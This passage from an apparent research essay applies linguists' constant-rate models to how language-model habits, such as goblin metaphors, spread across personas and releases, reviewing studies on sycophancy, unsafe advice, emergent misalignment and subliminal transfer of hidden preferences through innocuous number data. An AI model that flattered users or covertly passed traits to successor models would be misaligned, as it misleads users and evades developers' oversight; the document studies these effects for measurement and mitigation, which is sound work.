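where *p*ᵢ is the new form's share in that context, *k*ᵢ its log-odds at the starting date and *s* the rate of change. Each context has its own *k*, but they all share one *s*. Under Bailey's rule, contexts with a higher *k* would also have a higher *s*.

A similar result holds for Portuguese over a longer period. Speakers increasingly put the definite article before possessives, as in "o meu irmão" (literally "the my brother"), and the log-odds of using it rose by about 1.0 per century. Four features of the sentence, such as whether the noun named a relative, made the article more or less likely, and their effects hardly changed between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries.

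### "Do" in questions and negative sentences

The best-known case is the English verb "do". Medieval speakers said "he perceiveth not" where we say "he does not perceive", and they also formed questions without "do". The new pattern spread from about 1400, and was more common in some kinds of sentence than in others. Kroch fitted a separate logistic curve to each kind of sentence, using counts up to 1575 that Alvar Ellegård published in 1953. In each curve, *s* is the rate of change in log-odds per century, and *k* is the log-odds in 1350.

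| Kind of sentence | Modern example | Share with "do", 1500–1525 | Share with "do", 1550–1575 | *s* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative question | Did she not come? | 59.0% | 85.4% | 3.45 | −5.57 |
| Other question, verb with an object | When did she see him? | 24.2% | 73.7% | 3.62 | −6.58 |
| Other question, verb without an object | When did she come? | 21.1% | 42.3% | 3.77 | −8.08 |
| Negative statement | She did not come. | 7.8% | 38.0% | 3.74 | −8.33 |
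| Question about the object | What did she see? | 11.3% | 36.0% | 4.01 | −9.26 |

The values of *k* differ widely, corresponding to shares in 1350 of about 0.4% for negative questions and 0.01% for questions about the object. The values of *s* are similar, and a common rate of 3.70 fits all five kinds of sentence well. At that rate, a rise from 1% to 99% takes about 250 years. The curve for negative questions crosses 50% in about 1511, and the curve for questions about the object does so in about 1581.

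Between 1425–1475 and 1550–1575, the share of negative questions using "do" rose from 8.0% to 85.4%, and the share of negative statements using it rose from 1.2% to 38.0%. The increase was 77 percentage points in questions and 37 in statements, but the increases in log-odds were similar, at 4.2 and 3.9.

If the true rates were identical, chance would produce differences as large as those in the table more than 95% of the time. But the test could easily miss a real difference in rates because some of the samples are very small. Ellegård had only 25 negative questions from 1425–1475, two of them with "do".

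Kroch had a second reason to believe that the sentence types moved together. He traced the rise of "do" to a single change in grammar. In Middle English the main verb moved ahead of words like "not" and "never", as in Chaucer's "Quene Ester looked never". In Modern English the main verb stays after these words, and "do" is used where the grammar needs a verb in the earlier position. The old order with "never" should therefore have disappeared as fast as "do" spread, even though a phrase like "she never looked" contains no "do". Kroch estimated that the old order declined at a rate of 3.76 per century, almost exactly the common rate. This estimate corrects for sentences where "never" came first for another reason. He put these at 16%, and assumptions between 5% and 25% would have given rates from 3.38 to 4.32.

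Ordinary positive statements ("they do know it") fit less well. "Do" reached only 8% in them before it declined, and its log-odds rose by 2.82 per century, clearly less than 3.70. Kroch answers that speakers who left the verb in place could still choose whether to use "do" in such statements. If they used it in a fixed 8% or 9% of these cases, the underlying change advanced at about 4 per century. The assumption is reasonable, but it also shows that an analyst can turn an exception into a confirmation by describing the context differently.

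### The break at 1575 and a larger test

After 1575, the use of "do" no longer changed in the same direction in every sentence type. In negative statements it fell from 38% to 24% within a generation, while in some questions it continued to rise. Kroch thought the grammar had been reorganised at this point, and left the later data out of his fits.

The main objection is that nothing justifies this cut in the data. Logistic curves fitted to all of Ellegård's periods, up to 1700, have different slopes, which suggests that "do" entered different kinds of sentence at different times and spread faster in those it entered later. This contradicts both Bailey and Kroch. "Do" also tended to reach common verbs late and then spread quickly among them.

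Around 1575, "do" became less common in positive statements, negative statements and negative questions at the same time, so something did disturb the change. Linguists disagree about the cause. *Grammar Competition, Speaker Models and Rates of Change* (Kauhanen, 2023) notes that Anthony Warner attributes the fall to differences of register among the surviving texts and thinks everyday speech probably changed smoothly. Whatever the cause, the constant rate effect holds only while nothing else interferes, and researchers working with old texts can nearly always suspect interference.

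American English offers much better data. Between 1810 and 2009, American writers replaced "have not the power" with "do not have the power", and "have" came to behave like an ordinary verb in three other contexts too: questions, sentences with words like "still", and shortened clauses such as "if I did". A test with about 54,000 examples found no reliable difference in rate among the four contexts. In non-fiction, the log-odds of the new form rose by 0.055 per year, so the change would take 167 years to go from 1% to 99%. Separate estimates for the four contexts differ by at most 20 years. Even a sample this large cannot prove that the rates are equal, but a large difference is unlikely.

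In the same data, the change was slower in fiction, at 0.044 per year, or 207 years from 1% to 99%. Novelists have flattened the curve by giving the new form to lower-class characters when standard prose rarely used it, and by still giving the old form to characters in historical novels.

Kroch's hypothesis covers contexts that share a piece of grammar, but not genres or social groups. This limit matters for the comparison with language models, because a persona resembles a register more than a type of sentence. Rates sometimes match across groups. Women and men in early modern England gave up double negatives at about the same speed, and a new Welsh word for "you" spread at similar rates in different regions. But linguists have no general reason to expect such matches, and fiction is a clear case where the rates differ.

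### One choice with a fixed bias in each context

Women and men, or speakers in different parts of Wales, do not share a single mental grammar, so equal rates among them cannot come from a single choice inside each speaker that shows up in several contexts. Henri Kauhanen and George Walkden warned more generally that equal slopes neither prove a single cause nor necessarily follow from one. Kroch's equation also puts no limit on how far apart the values of *k* may be, so in principle a change could finish in one context before it started in another and still count as a single change.

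In 2018 they proposed a model that links the contexts. Speakers learn one underlying probability *P* of using the new grammar, and each context then raises or lowers it by a fixed bias *b*ᵢ between −1 and 1:

*p*ᵢ = *P* + *b*ᵢ · *P*(1 − *P*)

When *P* is 50%, the new form's share is 75% in a context with a bias of 1 and 25% in a context with a bias of −1. The bias has no effect when *P* is 0% or 100%, because a speaker who knows only one grammar has no choice to make.

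The model limits how far apart contexts can be. The most favourable context possible reaches 50% when *P* is 29%, and the least favourable does so when *P* is 71%. If *P* follows a logistic curve with rate *s*, it takes 1.76/*s* units of time to rise from 29% to 71%, about a fifth of the time it takes to rise from 1% to 99%.

This limit can show when similar slopes are a coincidence. In medieval English, speakers began to add "not" to the older negative word "ne". In Bavaria, writers replaced spellings like "tak" with "tag" ("day") as a pronunciation rule disappeared. The two changes happened to have similar slopes, so comparing slopes alone would treat them as one change. But some of their contexts are at least 300 years apart, and the model allows a gap of only about 105 years.

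But the limit may be too strict for real cases. For "do", the best fit allows a separation of at most about 57 years, whereas Kroch's separate curves put negative questions 70 years ahead of questions about the object. The model fits these data only with the largest possible bias in both contexts. In the American data, sentences with words like "still" changed about half a century before the others, but at the measured rate the model allows at most 32 years. Either those sentences belong partly to another change, or the model's range for bias, from −1 to 1, is too narrow.

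Kauhanen later compared several models with the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2*K* − 2 ln *L*

where *K* is the number of adjustable quantities in a model and *L* the probability of the observed data under its best settings. A lower value is better, so that extra flexibility has to pay for itself. The table shows how far each model was behind the best of the three. By convention, a model within 2 points of the best has strong support and one more than 10 points behind has almost none.

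| Data | Same rate in every context | Separate rate for each context | One choice with fixed biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do" up to 1575 | 0 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| "Do" up to 1700 | 29.2 | 0 | 44.4 |
| Order of verb and object | 68.1 | 29.9 | 0 |

Kroch's equation is the best model of the data for which he proposed it, though not decisively, but a model with separate rates is best when the later data are included. The third row concerns the English change from "if you any good have done" to "if you have done any good", with separate counts for positive, negative and quantified objects. The slopes differ between these objects, yet the best of the three models has one underlying choice, so a single cause does not require equal slopes. Kauhanen thinks each kind of object has its own fixed tendency to move to the other side of the verb, which a bias *b*ᵢ would measure.

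He also tried adding a curvature term to the two logistic models, and one of the resulting models beat all three models in the table on the second and third data sets. He left these versions out of the final comparison because nobody can say what the extra term would represent in a speaker's mind. That is a fair reason, but it means the winners depend partly on which models are considered.

The model meant to explain the constant rate effect does worst on the effect's most famous example. Kauhanen concludes that why the effect holds, if it does, is still an open question. For language models, a partial answer is that training under one prompt changes weights that the other prompts also use.

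### The goblin habit in log-odds

OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose by "nearly the same relative proportion" with and without the Nerdy prompt. This amounts to a constant rate of change in log-odds if mentions were rare in both contexts. When the probability *p* of a mention is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are almost the same as ln *p*. Doubling a small probability therefore adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, whether it rises from 0.1% to 0.2% (0.69) or from 1% to 2% (0.70). Doubling from 30% to 60% adds 1.25.

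OpenAI did not publish the rates, so several things remain unsettled. Suppose that mentions tripled both with the Nerdy prompt, from 20% to 60% of answers, and without it, from 0.1% to 0.3%. The log-odds would have risen by 1.8 with the prompt and by 1.1 without it. Equal relative growth would then be evidence against a constant rate, and Bailey's rule would describe the result better.

Legitimate mentions could also distort the comparison. Suppose 0.05% of ordinary answers mention goblins because the user asked about folklore, and goblin metaphors rise tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. Total mentions would rise only 2.5-fold. The near equality that OpenAI found suggests that these folklore answers were rare in its samples, or that they made up a similar share of goblin mentions under both prompts.

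The figures also cannot distinguish Kroch's equation from the model with fixed biases. While *P* is small, the fixed-bias model puts the share in each context close to (1 + *b*ᵢ)*P*, so every context grows by the same proportion, as under Kroch's equation, unless its bias is exactly −1. The two accounts diverge only when the habit becomes common. If a 78-fold gap between Nerdy and other answers, like the one in ChatGPT's production figures, appeared while both rates were low, a constant rate would put goblins in about 1.3% of the other answers when Nerdy reached 50%, whereas fixed biases would put them in at least 9%. Measurements from a model in which the habit had become that common could show which account fits better.

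### A toy model of partly shared personas

In Kroch's equation, every context moves equally far in log-odds. The earlier arithmetic for goblins used a shared term and a term for each persona, and assumed that training raises both equally. In the toy model below, which is an illustration and not a published result, the two terms can have different weights.

Let the log-odds of a habit under two personas be

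*z*₁ = *k*₁ + *a* · *u* + *b* · *v*₁

*z*₂ = *k*₂ + *a* · *u* + *b* · *v*₂

where *u* is a component that both personas share, *v*₁ and *v*₂ belong to one persona each, and *a* and *b* are the weights of the shared and separate components. (This *b* has nothing to do with the bias above.) A developer rewards the habit only under the first persona. Training then changes *u* and *v*₁ in proportion to their effect on *z*₁, by ε*a* and ε*b*, where ε is a small step, and it leaves *v*₂ alone. The first persona's log-odds rise by ε(*a*² + *b*²) and the second's by ε*a*². The second therefore moves

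*r* = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

times as far as the first. If *b* is zero, *r* is 1 and the rate is constant in Kroch's sense. If the two weights are equal, *r* is 0.5.

If *r* = 0.75, *a* is about 1.7 times *b*. If the habit then rises from 2% to 20% under the first persona, its log-odds go up by 2.51 there and by 1.88 under the second persona, where it rises from 0.1% to about 0.65%. The habit becomes ten times as common under the first persona and 6.5 times as common under the second. A developer who looked at percentage points would see a rise of 18 points under the first and about half a point under the second, and might conclude that the habit was confined to the first persona.

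The value of *r* does not depend on how fast the model learns. A larger step, a longer run or a different gradient-based method changes how quickly *z*₁ rises, but *z*₂ still rises at *r* times that rate. If the second persona's log-odds are plotted against the first's, all these runs should lie on one straight line with slope *r*. Curves plotted over time are harder to compare because their shape depends on the training method.

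OpenAI's tracking suggests a value of *r* close to 1, although "nearly the same" covers a range of values. With *r* at 0.9, a threefold rise under Nerdy would go with a 2.7-fold rise elsewhere. If the rates were low, the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in production give much lower values: about 0.58 for the Quirky personality, 0.35 for Friendly and 0.13 for Default. Goblin mentions fell under the two businesslike personalities. The toy model cannot reproduce a fall, because *a*² is never negative. A fall would require a component that pushes the habit up in one persona and down in another.

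### Straight lines across topics

The lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found between trained and untrained topics are of this kind. The training topics were medicine and extreme sports for unsafe advice, and law and medicine for flattery. The equation for each line is

Φ⁻¹(*p* on a new topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(*p* on the trained topic)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a share into a position on the bell curve. 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 2.3% becomes −2. The slope β has the same role as *r*. If β is 0.6, for example, a rise from 16% to 84% on the trained topic could accompany a rise from 2.3% to 21% on another.

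When training could change every layer, a single line for all five models accounted for at least 90% of the variation among runs in each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main analysis. Learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² across the runs, and the researchers also varied the length of training and the amount of data for one of the models. As in the toy model, these choices mostly moved a model along its line. Changing the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shifted the slope by at most 0.13, while training only the later layers lowered it more.

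For unsafe advice, the slopes were mostly below 1. The line from medical to do-it-yourself advice had a slope between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on which model judged the answers and what instructions it was given. The choice of judge affected the rates far more than the slope. Of more than half a million answers, 25.4% were labelled unsafe under one set of instructions and 4.3% under a stricter set, yet the relationship remained close to a straight line. For flattery, which appeared about as often on new topics as on the trained one, the slope was close to 1.

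Flattery thus looks like a constant rate effect, while unsafe advice looks more like Bailey's rule, with the trained topic both further ahead and changing faster. The obvious reason for this difference from human language is that fine-tuning targets a particular topic, whereas Kroch supposed that a change acts on a grammar shared by all contexts. Whatever the model learns specifically about medical advice does not affect its advice about power tools.

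Part of the shortfall could come from the choice of scale. Probits and log-odds are nearly proportional between 10% and 90% but diverge for rare behaviour. If a habit rises from 1% to 10% on one topic and from 0.1% to 1% on another, the slope is 0.96 in log-odds and 0.73 in probits. Anyone applying the method to goblins, which are probably rare outside playful personas, would need to choose the scale before judging whether the slope was below 1.

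The lines also have exceptions. For models trained on extreme sports and tested on medical advice, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether lines fitted to four models could predict the fifth. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the fifth model's own average. The median score was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 7 of the 50 tests scored below zero. The worst score was −6.81, again for OLMo-3-7B, partly because its rates on the new topic hardly varied and so left little to predict. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to warn a developer that a fifth of the answers on a new topic may be unsafe, but too large to predict a rise from 0.1% to 0.65%.

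All these slopes are between topics, and slopes between personas could be much lower. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, goblin training under a non-default prompt barely affected other personas in a fresh model. The same training clearly affected them if the model had already had goblin training under the default prompt. The slope between two personas may therefore depend on what the model learned before, and a line measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

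## How a habit passes from one model to the next

A new release may start from different weights than the model it replaces, but it can still pick up that model's habits from text the older model wrote. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, note that developers increasingly use model-written examples for SFT, and that earlier models often write or rank the answers in preference data. Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same question, with a judgement of which is better, and training on them makes answers like the better one more probable.

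### How the register label disappears

A developer who trains the next model on answers written under the Nerdy prompt may keep only the highest-scoring ones. If answers with goblin metaphors tend to score higher, these metaphors will be more common in the kept answers than in the full set. If the developer also leaves the prompt out of the training data, the next model learns to give such answers without it.

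In its account, OpenAI says that a verbal tic can spread when answers are reused in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or preference data, but it does not say whether the answers are stored with their prompts.

The prompt acts as a label for the register. A model that sees it during training can learn to use goblins often under Nerdy and rarely elsewhere. Without the prompt, the model can only learn the average rate,

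*p* = *w* · *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *p*₂

where *w* is the share of examples that come from Nerdy answers, *p*₁ the rate of goblin metaphors in those answers and *p*₂ the rate in the rest. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the examples come from Nerdy answers, that 20% of these contain a goblin, and that 0.1% of the others do. The average is 1.1%. A model that matched its training data exactly would then use goblins eleven times as often in ordinary answers as the ordinary examples do. Preference data lose their label in the same way. A pair may show that the goblin answer was better for someone who wanted a nerdy mentor, but without the prompt it teaches the model that the goblin answer is better for everyone.

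The answer still contains some of the label's information, because the sentences around a goblin metaphor are probably whimsical too. The next model may therefore learn the metaphor and the style together, and use both more often.

### Iterated learning

In iterated learning, a theory from linguistics, each learner's output becomes the next learner's input, as when children learn a language from parents who once learned it themselves. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out which languages such a chain produces in the long run. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible language before the learner hears any speech. The learner hears some utterances, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the new probabilities, and produces utterances for the next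 learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of a learner speaking a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. The first learner's input enters the chain only once, whereas the prior influences every learner. With two languages, the long-run probability of the first is

θ₁ = *q*₁₂ / (*q*₁₂ + *q*₂₁)

where *q*₁₂ is the chance that a learner who hears the second language acquires the first, and *q*₂₁ the chance of the opposite error. Suppose, for illustration, that the first "language" is a style full of goblins, that 10% of learners who hear it fail to acquire it, and that 1% of those who hear a plain style acquire goblins anyway. The long-run probability of the goblin style is 1/11, or 9%. A chain that began with goblins would still have an 18% chance of using them after 20 generations, so a habit can outlast its original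 cause for a long time even when it is on the way out.

A bias too weak to notice in one learner can have a large effect over a chain of learners. In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) taught 30 students invented words for six objects. Each object appeared ten times, and for most objects the word varied between two alternatives. The students roughly reproduced the proportions they had heard. For example, those who heard a word three times out of ten used it 3.6 times on average. Reali and Griffiths then formed ten chains of five students, in which each student learned from the previous one's answers. By the fourth generation, every student used only one word for each object.

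A control experiment with coin flips had the opposite result. The first student in each chain saw nine flips land one way and one the other, then predicted ten more, and the next student saw those predictions presented as results. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved towards an even split. Chains therefore don't always favour one variant, and their outcome depends on what people expect.

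The theory predicts that a habit's long-run frequency in language models depends on what new models are inclined to produce, not on how strongly the first model had the habit. Mentions of goblins would fade unless pretraining already favoured them or someone kept selecting them. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) added selection to the theory in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. If each model settles on the most probable hypothesis, as they assume, a slight initial preference grows into near certainty. If a filter, such as a reward for creature metaphors, removes some hypotheses between generations, the chain settles on one that is probable among those that remain.

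These results assume that every generation starts with the same prior, but new pretraining data would change it. A developer could at least measure a particular model's prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) does this by running the chain through prompts, without changing any weights. If a model repeatedly continued its own metaphors and they drifted towards goblins, the model would have a bias towards goblins that needed no further reward.

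### What happens when models learn from their own outputs

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory on two models with 7 billion parameters. For each of ten generations, they fine-tuned the original model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. A score for how consistently sentence structure matched meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score held up only when another model selected the passages that conveyed their content best; discarding 30% of passages at random did not preserve it. A rare goblin metaphor would presumably be among the first things to disappear from such a chain unless the selection favoured it.

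Roe and colleagues studied habits more directly. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky", and then trained a series of models on their predecessors' answers. Another model scored each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the starting level in the fourth cycle or later.

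With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly held steady or faded. The lucky trait grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated a case of growth with ten new random seeds, none reproduced it. Larger training sets preserved traits better, in some runs for 20 cycles, but did not strengthen them. When models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. The growth also tended to spoil the text, and one model with the lucky trait ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

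The exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as better than the initial model's. Traits often grew from cycle to cycle, sometimes to an extreme, when they continued training the same weights. Growth mostly stopped when they restarted from the initial model each time, because a restarted model can only copy the previous model's behaviour, while continued training adds each cycle's changes to the earlier ones.

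These experiments show that text alone can preserve a trait, because in the supervised runs nothing else passed from one cycle to the next. It is less clear how well they predict commercial releases. The models and datasets were small, and the researchers tested each trait with only 12 questions. The DPO setup also relies on someone always preferring the newer model's answers. Users who enjoy flattery might do so for a while, but users would probably tire of repeated goblin metaphors.

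### A word whose odds nearly triple with every release

The 175% rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1 means that its use multiplied by 2.75. Suppose that every release multiplied the odds of the word by this factor, starting from one response in 10,000. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the number of releases *n* needed to make them even satisfies

2.75ⁿ = 9,999, so *n* = ln 9,999 / ln 2.75 ≈ 9.1

| Releases | Responses with the word |
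|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 47% |
| 10 | 71% |

This is logistic growth with a release as the unit of time. The word would stay below 2% for five releases and then rise from 11% to 47% in two.

Real releases may not follow this pattern, because the factor comes from one word in one release. "Gremlin" rose by only 52% at the same time, and at that rate it would take 22 releases to reach half of all responses. A different reward could speed up the growth, slow it or reverse it. Growth would also probably stop well before the word reached half of all responses, because many responses have no room for a metaphor.

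New models also learn from text that their predecessors did not write. Suppose a share *w* of the training examples comes from the previous model, with selection multiplying the odds of the word by 2.75, and the rest comes from people who use it at a rate *h*. If the next model matches its data exactly, then while the word is rare its new rate is about

*p*′ = 2.75 · *w* · *p* + (1 − *w*) · *h*

The word keeps growing only if 2.75*w* is greater than 1, so more than 36% of the examples must come from the previous model. With *w* at 20% and *h* at 0.01%, its rate settles at about 0.018%. The same selection would carry the word into half of all responses in a closed loop, but here, where people wrote most of the data, it does not even double the word's use. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) describes a similar effect on text quality. In its experiments,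 which repeatedly fine-tuned a small GPT model, even a modest share of real data kept the training stable.

### Subliminal learning

Removing every mention of a habit from the training data may not stop another model from learning it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. In the most successful run that used Qwen's usual system prompt, the teacher was told it loved wolves, and the student mentioned wolves in 50.4%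 of its answers about animals, up from 8.9% before training.

The student never sees the prompt that gave the teacher its preference, so the original label is missing here too. But the prompt used to train the student can become a new label. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed Qwen's usual prompt. Another student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under the Qwen prompt. If the same happens with reused answers, a developer who trains on them under the default prompt may attach the habit to the default persona.

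Researchers have proposed several explanations for how numbers can carry a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews evidence that most of the effect depends on the few places where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. It also describes a model in which raising the probability of "owl" raised the probability of "087". Cloud and colleagues argued that a shared starting point matters because a student that begins with the teacher's original weights moves towards the teacher when it learns to imitate any of the teacher's outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the connection between a preference and particular numbers is essentially arbitrary, so a student with a different starting point would not share it.

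In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how closely a student's starting point has to match its teacher's. They used small Pythia models that differ in their random weights before pretraining, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median rise among those students.

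| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore does not require a shared starting model, but it is far stronger with one. The table's medians leave out the students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller than those medians.

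Tang and colleagues also disagree with Nief and colleagues about LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of a model about 40 times smaller and still found subliminal learning. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, though it may well be fragile in larger models.

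Experiments have also given conflicting results about what carries the preference. Earlier studies of chat models found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random one, drawn so that every number stayed about as common as in the teacher's answers. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. A student may also acquire a different preference from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often picked up similar preferences, and that a related preference sometimes increased more than the original.

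The risk of passing a habit to a new release is probably greatest in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues removed texts that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal, but the preference still passed to the student. A few hundred distinct texts, each used repeatedly, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the training calculation greatly weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. A developer who removed goblins from the text but kept the probabilities of a teacher that favours them might therefore leave in place the main way the habit spreads.

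GPT-5.5's goblins do not require such an explanation, since the words themselves were in its SFT data.

### Recurrent expressions across releases

If reused answers often pass habits on to later models, the same expressions should recur in successive releases. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, reviewed the evidence for eight developers up to 1 October 2026. They define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that is only weakly connected to what the situation requires. This definition would usually cover praise for every question, but not a technical term that an explanation needs.

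The review documents many such patterns but found few comparable measurements of the newest models. Published studies usually test older models, and users who complain often don't give the exact version. A product's name can also stay the same when the model changes. In September 2026, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version designed to repeat itself less. Someone who compared answers from before and after the replacement might not have known they came from two models.

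Even good measurements would show only an association. Two releases may share a habit because one learned from the other's answers, because both learned from the same web pages, or because the people who judged their answers had the same tastes. According to Wu and colleagues, Juzek and Ward identified 21 overused words by comparing human scientific abstracts with GPT-3.5's, and suggested preference training as a plausible contributor. If that is right, the same words could reappear in each release even if no model learned from an earlier one's answers.

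To demonstrate inheritance, a developer would have to train two copies of a new model that differed only in whether their data included the old model's answers. OpenAI does not report doing this, but it did find goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data. That is better evidence than a similarity between releases, because it shows that the model trained on examples of the habit.

### From models to people and back

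Words that models use unusually often may also reach later models through people who pick them up. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) analysed 22.1 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts, comparing episodes from before and after 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release. Use of 20 words that researchers associate with language models rose by about 23% on a weighted average, while their synonyms showed no significant change. "Surpass" rose from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, but "realm" and "crucial", also on the list, became significantly less common.

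Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not establish that models caused the rise. Some of the words may already have been spreading. "Align" also rose, from 18.8 to 25.6 uses per million, perhaps partly because guests on technology podcasts now talk about aligning AI. If people learned some of these words from models, later models could learn them from transcripts of those people's conversations, but the study did not test this.

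Habits return to models more directly through written text. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. A model that trains on those abstracts will learn their vocabulary as ordinary scientific English, because nothing in the text marks it as another model's habit.

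## How to measure leakage and limit it

OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training but had no comparison model trained without the Nerdy reward. Zhao and colleagues tested many prompts, but only after training. A sound test for leakage would measure a habit throughout training, under many personas, and compare the results with those from a control model.

### A test for leakage

1. Choose a behaviour and write a rule for counting it. For goblins, the rule might include creature metaphors and exclude answers about folklore.
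2. Measure its rate under every persona before training, using the same questions each time.
3. Train one copy of the model under each persona, with the same lesson for all. Train control copies on the same material without the behaviour, for instance with other metaphors in place of the goblins.
4. Save each copy at several points during training and test it under every persona. Each checkpoint then gives a grid of training persona by test persona.
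5. Repeat the tests with prompts that the model never saw in training, and with tasks other than chat.
6. Subtract the change in the control copy from the change in each cell.

The cells where the two personas match show whether the model learned the behaviour, and the other cells show how far it spread. The full row also shows patterns that narrowness averages out, such as spread mainly to similar personas.

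Measurements of leakage need controls because training changes more than the behaviour of interest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in answer length explained most of why a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once. Length could also distort a count of goblin mentions, since a longer answer has more room for a metaphor. Counting mentions per thousand words as well as per answer would reveal this distortion.

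*Inoculation Adapters* offers useful categories for the unseen prompts. It tested models trained under a prompt about a malicious, evil assistant, using unrelated prompts and ones that negated the training prompt, copied its sentence structure, used its keywords innocently or named the subject of the training data. A test of Nerdy could include "You are not a nerdy mentor" and a prompt for a physics teacher, along with paraphrases of the original. Another model also searched for harmful prompts in 20 conversations with each trained model. The 50 worst prompts from each were pooled and tried on every model, which can expose triggers that nobody thought to list.

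Test questions also need variants. Dubiński and colleagues wrote theirs in matched pairs. In one pair, used on models trained on some poisonous seafood recipes, only the cue differed: one question was about how to make a quick buck in general, and the other about how to make one in the maritime industry. They also found that averages can hide opposite trends in individual questions. As the share of insecure code in another training set grew, misalignment rose on average but fell at some stages for individual questions.

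Whether a test finds leakage can depend on the rule for counting an answer as unsafe. Mukherjee and colleagues compared how models trained on good and bad medical advice answered questions about do-it-yourself jobs. Under one set of instructions to the judging model, training on bad advice raised the rate of unsafe answers by 34 to 96 percentage points. Under a stricter set, the difference was never more than 10 points and once fell slightly below zero. A developer should therefore settle the rule before training and check some judgements by hand.

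### Percentage points and log-odds

The table shows an invented result after training under Nerdy.

| Test persona | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2% | 17% | 15 | 2.31 |
| Default | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 2.31 |
| Professional | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Measured in log-odds, the habit increased as much in Default as in Nerdy, and only Professional changed less. In percentage points, the habit seems to have stayed almost entirely within Nerdy, but the tenfold rise in Default also matters in practice because most users talk to that persona.

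Log-odds are undefined when a test finds no examples of the behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the same problem in their probit fits by using (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1) as the rate, where *k* is the number of answers with the behaviour and *n* is the total. With no examples, this gives about 0.5% for 100 answers and 0.05% for 1,000. The tests before and after training should be the same size, because otherwise the estimated rate could change even if the behaviour did not.

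### How many answers a test needs

To tell two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, a test needs roughly this many answers in each condition:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the formula gives about 23,500 answers per condition, which should contain about 24 goblins at the lower rate and 47 at the higher. Detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 answers per condition.

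Published tests are far smaller. Mukherjee and colleagues used between 85 and 396 questions per topic, which was enough because the behaviours they studied were common. A test with 85 answers would miss a habit that appears in 0.1% of answers 92% of the time.
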